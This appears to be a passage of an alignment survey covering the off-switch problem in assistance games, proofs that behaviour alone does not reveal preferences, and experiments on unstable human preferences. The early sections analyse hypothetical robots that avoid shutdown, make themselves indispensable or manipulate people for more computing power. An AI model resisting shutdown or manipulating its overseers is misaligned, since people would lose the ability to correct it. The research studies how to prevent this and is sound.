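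Defenders of assistance games answer that a robot with a correct posterior doesn't need correcting. They argue that people distrust fixed goals because whoever writes one down is bound to leave something out, whereas this robot's goal comes from all the evidence it can find. The Arbital article agrees that, given a prior that reliably led to the right values, the remaining problem would be to build an AI that used it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can produce such a prior, and many critics want an off switch because they expect that nobody will.

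A well-specified robot should also keep gathering information for a very long time. If it expects to be useful for a billion years, taking a thousand of them to learn one more fact about what people want uses only a millionth of the total. That is worth doing if there is more than about a one-in-a-million chance that the fact will double the value of the remaining years. This is a good reason to expect the robot to be patient, but not to expect it to accept shutdown, because staying on to gather evidence is the option that beat shutting down in the example above.

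The more promising reply is to give the robot a much richer set of hypotheses, perhaps with nonparametric models, which can grow more complex as evidence comes in. This makes it harder for the robot to become confident of something false. Suppose the faulty robot in Carey's game had assigned a 1% probability to its formula having the wrong sign. After the human ordered the safe action and then a shutdown, the robot would assign more than 99% probability to the sign being wrong and θ being 1, and it would shut down.

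That works because somebody thought to include the right alternative. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can contain their own errors.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is skeptical of the broader claim that it is hard to build capable AI systems that people could shut down before they caused an existential catastrophe. An argument from self-preservation, for example, must make assumptions about all of a system's goals and how it weighs them, because respect for human preferences and welfare could outweigh staying on. A robot in an assistance game has only the goal of satisfying human preferences, so it would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe only if it were badly wrong about those preferences or about the consequences of its actions.

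### Conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, look for conditions that guarantee a good result without assuming that the robot is playing an assistance game. They prove that the human's expected utility is at least zero, a neutral level, if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience.** The robot would certainly shut down if the human asked, including in situations where the human doesn't in fact ask.
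- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the robot continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down. The human may also ask when there is no need.
- **Caution.** Shutting the robot down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero. This stops the robot from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The proof has two cases. If continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient robot complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the human does at least as well overall as with a shutdown, and caution means that a shutdown is worth at least zero. The guarantee still allows some manipulation if the robot does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it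 more computing power.

Carey and Everitt also prove that an assistance-game robot will shut down when it should if it knows the human's preferences, knows what the human has observed and can control whether it shuts down, and if the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. They say these assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

A robot can do harm just because its prior about the person is wrong. In one of their examples, a robot has to find out which of three options someone wants. It can manipulate the person and then infer the true preference from the distorted answer, which yields more than 2/3 on average if the robot is right about how manipulation affects them. If it is wrong, it gets −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. A robot that does what the person asks without manipulating them gets 2/3 either way.

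Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which designers don't have. If they did, they could program it in and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short, because the theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

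### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, stops relying on uncertainty to produce deference and makes deference a goal in its own right. The robot has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. This requires a limit on how much the task can be worth.

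Nayebi proves that in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, with messages added, the robot's best policy is always to wait for approval. The result holds whatever each player knows and however often the human makes mistakes. A robot that is certain what the human wants still waits, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on its beliefs about the human. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference. It also prevents a sign error in the task reward, like the one Carey describes, from making the robot ignore the off switch.

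A sign error in the first objective could still cause a violation. Nayebi proves that when the robot has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors, but the proof assumes that the errors are small in every situation. Nayebi also says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible robot can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee that the human benefits, the theorem reintroduces Carey and Everitt's assumptions of vigilance and caution. If Alice approves a bad plan, the robot carries it out. Over many rounds, the formula for tolerable error is informative only if the task's worst-case value when nothing has gone wrong is at least as high as the most a single round can yield, which is a demanding condition.

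Thorstad's other complaint is that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. In the file-deletion game, a robot that always waits and says nothing earns 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's robot can send messages, and if it tells the human which kind of code it has, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations. The average payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than acting without permission. The tax disappears in this game because the robot has only one fact to report and the human can easily understand it. A robot that knows far more than it can explain would still have to wait for a poorly informed answer.

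## Proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

When Alice turns down a hotel, the robot concludes that the booking is probably worth less to her than it thought. This inference needs some assumption about how Alice's wants lead to her answers. In the off-switch games, the robot always assumed that she was rational, or that she made mistakes at a known rate or by a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, a robot could learn nothing about a person's reward, however much behaviour it saw.

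### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R).

The robot has to work out the planner p and the reward function R from the person's policy π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is that one planner produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives.

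Suppose Alice picks cake over salad every time. Three very simple pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful robot would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| Greedy: picks whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for cake, 0 for salad | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cake, 0 for salad | Salad |

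Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each puts all the information about Alice's behaviour into either the planner or the reward and leaves almost nothing in the other. Someone who knows Alice might say instead that she enjoys cake, cares about her health, and gives in to temptation more often than she would like, and this explanation predicts exactly the same lunches.

A robot that can't identify the reward might still hope to play safe. Its regret is the value of the best policy under the true reward minus the value of the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for robots that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy π that the robot follows:

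max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In other words, the robot can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the robot brings Alice one of two dishes. The worst mistake is to bring a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. If the robot tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret in that case is 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

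### Why simplicity does not help

Every set of data fits some contrived theory, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple theories. The idea that Alice hates cake and always picks what she hates seems contrived, so a preference for simplicity ought to count against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has two steps:

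1. Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour is also a recipe for producing it, because one can run the planner on the reward. The simplest explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for her behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it is enough to add a reward of zero.

The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the reward and the planner, because the reversal leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program.

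Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning ones that can briefly express steps like "take the maximum" or "reverse the sign". They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the one-character program "0".

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They doubt that anyone could easily formalise this conjecture, since an exact definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem. They offer three pieces of evidence. First, a sensible account has to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so any account includes information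 about whoever wrote it as well as about Alice. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

A simplicity prior fails to single out the sensible explanation whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, the prior favours the degenerate explanations, possibly by a huge margin. The usual prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a sensible explanation that was 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is still only about as likely as the degenerate ones and its own mirror image.

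The word "roughly" allows for some difference in complexity. Two minus signs might add ten bits, a factor of about a thousand in probability, so some simplicity priors would favour ordinary planners over perverse ones. But those odds would depend on the choice of programming language, and Alice's behaviour could not confirm or correct them.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

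### Why more observation does not help

Researchers already knew of milder cases in which different rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes none of Alice's choices, and it doesn't matter which version the robot learns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if the robot knows Alice is noisily rational, her behaviour determines her reward only up to a "potential", which works like a bonus that she gains on reaching a situation and loses on leaving it. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the robot watches her in environments that differ enough in how actions change the world, what it learns will carry over to new ones, even if it never identifies the reward fully.

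Observing a person in more environments doesn't help when their planner is unknown. If Alice goes to a new restaurant and picks the fruit, the indifferent planner needs one more entry, and the greedy planner's reward function needs one more 1. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the robot already knows what she would do everywhere, so those entries are there from the start.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person's behaviour but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the record must give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in each therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. A longer record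 doesn't help if it would also be identical in both worlds.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are sensible, unlike the degenerate ones. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by how confident he looks, expect to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, and she is acting rationally in both cases.

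Alice's beliefs are as hidden here as her reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much can be inferred about an agent's model of the world from its behaviour. Examining Alice's thinking directly might settle the question, but only if somebody could tell which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

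Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument without a theorem. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which computing power is unlimited and a complete table lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of Alice would imitate her and order the cake. To make better decisions than she does, a machine has to know which of her actions are mistakes. More accurate predictions don't help it identify them, because many ways of dividing her behaviour into aims and mistakes predict it equally well. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing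 a complete model of human behaviour.

Even so, Christiano considers inferring goals from users a particularly promising approach to AI safety. In a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple model of their errors works. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might eventually provide a better model, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

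### How wrong can the planner be?

In practice, every method assumes some planner, so it matters how much error in that assumption a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot with unlimited data that assumes one planner while the person has another. They prove the following:

- **Perfect rationality** tolerates no error at all.
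- **Noisy rationality** leads the robot to the right best policies exactly when the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. The theorem also requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.
- **To recover the full ranking of policies**, good and bad, the person really has to be noisily rational, though the robot can be wrong about β.
- **With a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions change the world**, almost no planner guarantees even the right best policies.

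The condition on best policies is fairly lenient. Suppose salad is better for Alice by her own standards. The robot infers this correctly if she picks salad 55% of the time, even if her lapses look nothing like random noise, but it concludes that she prefers cake if she picks cake 55% of the time. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can therefore handle many occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that people make more often than not.

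*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had presumed it would in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, so that the two are almost unrelated. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world.

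For example, suppose someone discounts next year's rewards by a factor of 0.9 and tends to refuse a loan that is worth 89.5 today and costs 100 to repay next year. The loan's net value to them is 89.5 − 90 = −0.5, which a robot could work out from how often they refuse. If the robot assumes a factor of 0.91, it will infer that repaying costs only about 98.9. But at the person's real factor of 0.9, a loan with that repayment cost would be worth taking, with a net value of about 0.5.

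Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, with a distance close to 1. But the distance ignores how much is at stake, so a large distance can go with a small loss. With β = 1, a person who values cake 0.002 more than salad picks it 50.05% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time. A robot could easily confuse these two people, whose rankings are opposite, but neither would lose much if it did.

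These theorems are about what a method can guarantee, so they don't show how often it will fail. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

Even knowing how a person plans is sometimes not enough to work out what they want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study people who discount hyperbolically, as behavioural research suggests people do. In their example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

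The person's behaviour depends on the planner. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, while a naive person buys it but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and so never buys it.

Skalse and Abate prove that a person's behaviour is consistent with rewards that have different best policies at almost any constant discount rate, even if the robot knows which kind of person it is watching and how steeply they discount. So a robot that plans for the person at a constant rate, perhaps to keep them from changing their mind at the gym door, can't work out from their behaviour alone which policy is best for them.

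### People read each other's wants

An obvious objection to these proofs is that people work out what others want from their behaviour all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can often tell what someone is trying to do even when they fail, and so can help them. Their program imitates this ability by modelling a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again.

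Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people manage it. But their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational. (This is a version of David Hume's point that facts alone never settle what ought to be.)

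The objection therefore shows that usable assumptions exist, at least for everyday situations, but doesn't identify them. A designer can avoid writing them down by learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do in *Supervised Reward Inference*, but somebody then has to supply examples in which the reward is known.

### An assistance game already has a planner

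Defenders of assistance games can also reply that the theorem doesn't apply to these games. The game specifies how the human acts, either by following their part of the best pair of policies or by being noisily rational, so the robot never faces an unknown planner. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise relies on the assumption that some players are approximately optimal.

This answer is mathematically complete, so the remaining dispute is about whether the planner is right, and Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to that question. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they argue that no planner will be entirely right outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The person's expectations about others also matter. *Jointly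 Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an action can have different values under the same preferences, depending on how the player plans and what they expect their partner to do.

A weaker assumption about a person's behaviour is more likely to be true, but it also reveals less about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which Russell co-wrote, begins by assuming only that a person's average loss, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero as they learn. A robot can then find the best action in each situation simply by assigning all the reward to whatever the person did there last time. This is the greedy explanation of Alice's cake, and it is harmless here only because the paper assumes that the person ends up choosing well.

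The robot isn't guaranteed to learn any more than that, because for any method it uses, there is some human learner for whom its error about the rest of the reward never goes away. If the person's choices instead approach noisy rationality with a known β, the robot can also learn how much better one option is than another from how often the person makes each choice.

### Asking instead of watching

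Most of these results concern a robot that only watches. An assistance game also lets the person teach the robot, and a robot can ask questions. Teaching and questions help a great deal with ambiguities that arise only because the robot was limited to watching. Asking Alice whether she hopes to beat Bob would show which of the two explanations of her call is right, provided she answered honestly.

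But Alice's answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy can include everything she would say, and Christiano's table lists her reply to every question. If she says she wants to eat better, an indifferent planner can produce that sentence just as it can produce her order for cake, so the robot still needs an assumption that connects what she says to what she wants.

The assumption that people usually mean what they say about their wants is much easier to accept than a full theory of human error. It would probably be enough for simple choices such as what to have for lunch, but it is less reliable for larger questions about what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing only the order of the questions changed people's answers.

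## Experiments on whether people have stable preferences

The proofs about whether a robot could infer Alice's reward assume that she has one. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested that assumption, mostly by asking people for the same preference in two ways and comparing the answers. If a person has a fixed reward and knows it, the answers should agree apart from random slips. When they don't, the person may have no reward, a reward that changes, or a reward they don't know.

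### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

"Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions" (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested whether people favor the same bet when they choose between two bets as when they price each one. Each pair had a P bet, which offered a high chance of winning a small amount, and a $ bet, which offered a lower chance of winning a larger amount. In one pair, both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time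 and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

Random slips don't explain this. Students chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people have one true ranking and sometimes misreport it, but no error rates matched the data. Noisy rationality is a more detailed model of the same kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

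A robot would conclude that Alice values the P bet more if it asked her to choose between the bets, but would conclude the opposite if it asked her to price them. This is evidence that no single reward explains all of a person's answers.

In another experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven of them still reversed at least some of the time. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcripts, a student chose the P bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet. Someone could sell him the $ bet for 550, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the same trades could be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion,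 three changed only after hearing about this cycle, and two refused to change any.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, where people played with their own money. When players chose the P bet from a favourable pair, they priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals still occurred after Grether and Plott changed the method.

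### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. For the keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

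Almost all the students, however, valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much it was worth to them. This counts against the assumption that people know their reward, because a reward function includes how much each option is worth as well as how the options rank. A robot needs those amounts to decide whether a nicer hotel is worth another $100.

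In later experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not noticeably narrow over nine rounds. Everyone asked for more money to hear longer noises, so each person's prices looked consistent. A robot watching one such person could infer a precise and consistent reward whose scale came from the payment the person happened to consider first.

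In a version with payments ten times larger, the anchor again affected people's prices, but not where they ranked the noise on a list of annoyances such as missing a bus. Perhaps their dislike of the noise was stable and only the price they put on it was arbitrary. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) challenges even the assumption that people know their own tastes. Its title refers to the boys in Mark Twain's novel who give Tom their belongings for a turn at whitewashing a fence, a chore he presents as a treat.

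Most later tests of anchoring on prices have found smaller effects than the 2003 experiment did. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in the 2003 experiment. It was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as the price another person had paid. In an experiment in Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a die to produce their own anchors. The half with the higher numbers asked about 5% more for a bottle of wine, a difference that could be due to chance.

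The most recent review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026), is much larger, covering 2,601 effects on judgements of all kinds. It finds a large average effect, even after allowing for publication bias, but reduced or no effects when the numbers are random. The original keyboard result therefore probably overstates how easily an irrelevant number can change the price people put on something. Numbers that seem informative do affect these prices, but that is partly sensible, since a price can be evidence of quality.

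### The same outcome in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same two responses in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

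This result has held up well. FORRT's page on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists four replications, all successful, one with more than 7,000 participants. One objection was that people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, tested more precise wording and still found the effect. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion* reports that Kahneman and Tversky's earlier experiments on gains and losses have also replicated in many countries, with about 90% of the main contrasts holding.

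Both versions describe the same outcomes, so if Alice has a reward and is not indifferent between the programmes, at least one of the two answers must be a mistake. The experiment does not show which answer is mistaken, and the impossibility theorem gives a general reason why behaviour alone could not show it.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

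Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the test to people who compare chatbot answers, as in RLHF. Fifty participants picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a separate page, which sometimes showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

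These experiments cast more doubt on whether people know their own preferences than on whether they have them. Someone who barely cares which of two answers is better has little reason to remember which one they picked. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same comparisons only 56% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. In experiments on moral attitudes, where people start with stronger views, they notice between a third and a half of the changes. But a swap can have lasting effects. In experiments Wu cites, people's later choices of faces followed the swapped ones, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

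### Plans that change when the day comes

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tedious computer tasks between two dates. When the first date arrived, participants could divide the tasks again, and they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had in advance. Similar choices about money showed very little of this pattern. More than half of the participants accepted a free option that made their earlier plan more likely to count, so they apparently expected to change their minds.

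Some people seem not to expect their preferences to change. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied members of American gyms who paid more than $70 a month. They went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17, when they could have paid $10 per visit with a ten-visit pass.

Time-inconsistent choice only indirectly challenges the assumption that a person's reward is stable, because someone who discounts hyperbolically can change plans while their reward stays fixed, as in the previous section's gym example. Even then, the robot has to decide whether to follow the plan Alice made last week or the one she prefers today.

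### Slovic's thesis

Paul Slovic (1995) proposed a common explanation for such results. People construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than reporting it from a complete ranking they already have. The wording and form of the question affect which considerations come to mind. Asking for a price draws attention to the prize, and mentioning deaths draws attention to the chance of avoiding them.

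*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this thesis to the ratings people give AI systems. It places answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, where people answer a question on which they have no view, to preferences that stay the same over time and across wordings. Constructed preferences lie in between, giving some information about what a person cares about but possibly not holding in a new context.

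In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a greeting and a routine offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated the harm of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Most ratings were much steadier. When two requests had equivalent meanings, their ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgements of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

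Averaging doesn't necessarily remove the inconsistency, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but they left open whether this would produce better-trained models.

### Do people discover their preferences?

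Plott (1996) offered a rival account, the discovered-preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. On this view, people choose impulsively at first in an unfamiliar setting, but with practice, feedback and real incentives they come to choose what they want. Anomalies in laboratory experiments would then mostly be due to participants' inexperience.

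Some evidence supports this. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced preference reversals by having people value bets in markets with several traders. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer when they thought about it, though an experimenter was pressing them to.

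The evidence on incentives is less clear. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller anchoring effects, but Li and colleagues found no discernible difference, and the metastudy found a small difference or none. The casino players reversed their preferences even though their own money was at stake.

Markets can also make people agree on a price without helping them discover their preferences. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid for payments to hear the unpleasant noise. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, as the discovered-preference hypothesis would predict. But groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, while groups that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents. If the students had been discovering how much they minded the noise, the two sets of groups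 should have moved towards the same price.

Even if Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis is right, assistance games need to change. Alice's reward would still be fixed, but the game could no longer assume that she knows it before the first move. The robot would have to help her find out what she wants while learning it from her.

### Biases as a good use of limited thought

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed resource-rational accounts, which explain many biases while still assuming that a person has a stable reward. Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops when more thought would improve the decision too little to justify them. The best mental procedure maximises the expected value of the resulting decision minus the value of the time and effort used to reach it.

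A simple example reproduces the preference reversal. Suppose someone pricing the $ bet starts from its $16 prize, which is about $12 too high. Each step of further thought halves the remaining error, but is worth the effort only if it removes more than $1 of error. A fourth step would reduce the error from $1.50 to 75 cents, so they should stop after three and price the bet at about $5.50. The P bet is worth almost exactly its $4 prize, so they leave its price at $4. Someone who slightly prefers the safer P bet will therefore still put a higher price on the $ bet.

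If the penalty for errors is ten times as large, six steps are best and the remaining error is about 19 cents. This version of the account therefore predicts that higher stakes will greatly reduce the bias, but the mixed evidence on incentives doesn't clearly support that prediction.

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly suggested that shortcuts in pricing might save effort and give nearly optimal results outside experiments like theirs, which were designed to exploit those shortcuts. Schrater, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, helped develop a related model in which an agent has to infer its own preferences. The agent does so rationally but still shows some of the same anomalies as people.

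In an assistance game, resource rationality replaces random error with error that depends on a person's starting point and how much effort thinking takes. A robot given both could correct for the bias and infer the person's reward function. But resource rationality is another assumption about how people turn their preferences into choices.

### Armstrong's partial models

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the impossibility theorem, argues in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* that humans don't have the knowledge assistance games assume they have. In his view, a person has a collection of partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each one. Their concepts apply reliably only in ordinary situations, and what they say they want is a simplification of whichever model they have in mind. Their "true" reward has to be constructed by combining these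 pieces.

In Armstrong's example, an AI asks someone what they really want. They say money, and when the AI asks if they are sure, they say yes. An AI that assumes people know their reward may take this as settled and start maximising money. If it assumed people have only partial models, it would keep asking. It might describe a life in which the person is rich but can't buy anything and everyone despises them. Armstrong accepts that the usual assumption is harmless in many circumstances and expects disaster only when a system pushes it to the extreme.

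The person in Armstrong's example would sincerely say "money" every time they were asked, because they are thinking of ordinary life, where money buys things, so the robot would learn nothing about situations they have never considered by repeating the question. A defender could reply that a well-designed assistance-game robot would also doubt a one-word answer, since people misspeak. But if the robot treats the answer as a noisy report of a known fact, hearing it again should reduce that doubt.

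The experiments partly support this picture. People ranked familiar products consistently, and those who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected by anchors. But the students in the 2003 experiment disagreed widely about the price of wine and chocolates, even though both are ordinary products. Armstrong's proposal also leaves a large problem unsolved, because different ways of combining the pieces could produce different rewards, and he acknowledges that the process might fail.

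### Noise, bias or no reward

If people have a stable reward and report it with random error, averaging enough answers should cancel the error, and different ways of asking should give the same result. Preference reversals contradict this prediction, since the prices people gave continued to disagree with their choices after repetition and careful reflection. The disease problem does too, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the gap between responses to the two wordings. These results are therefore hard to reconcile with a fixed reward plus random error.

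These experiments don't rule out the possibility that people have a fixed reward and systematic biases, such as a tendency to overprice long shots. Any new anomaly can be explained by adding another bias to a stable reward, or by saying that people construct their preferences when asked. Which explanation is right affects what a robot can learn by asking questions. If Alice has a stable reward and her biases are regular, the robot should get closer to that reward by asking her in several ways and modelling each bias. If she has no settled view about how much a quiet hotel room is worth, further questions may produce a consistent price, as they did with the noise, but the questions will have helped to create it.

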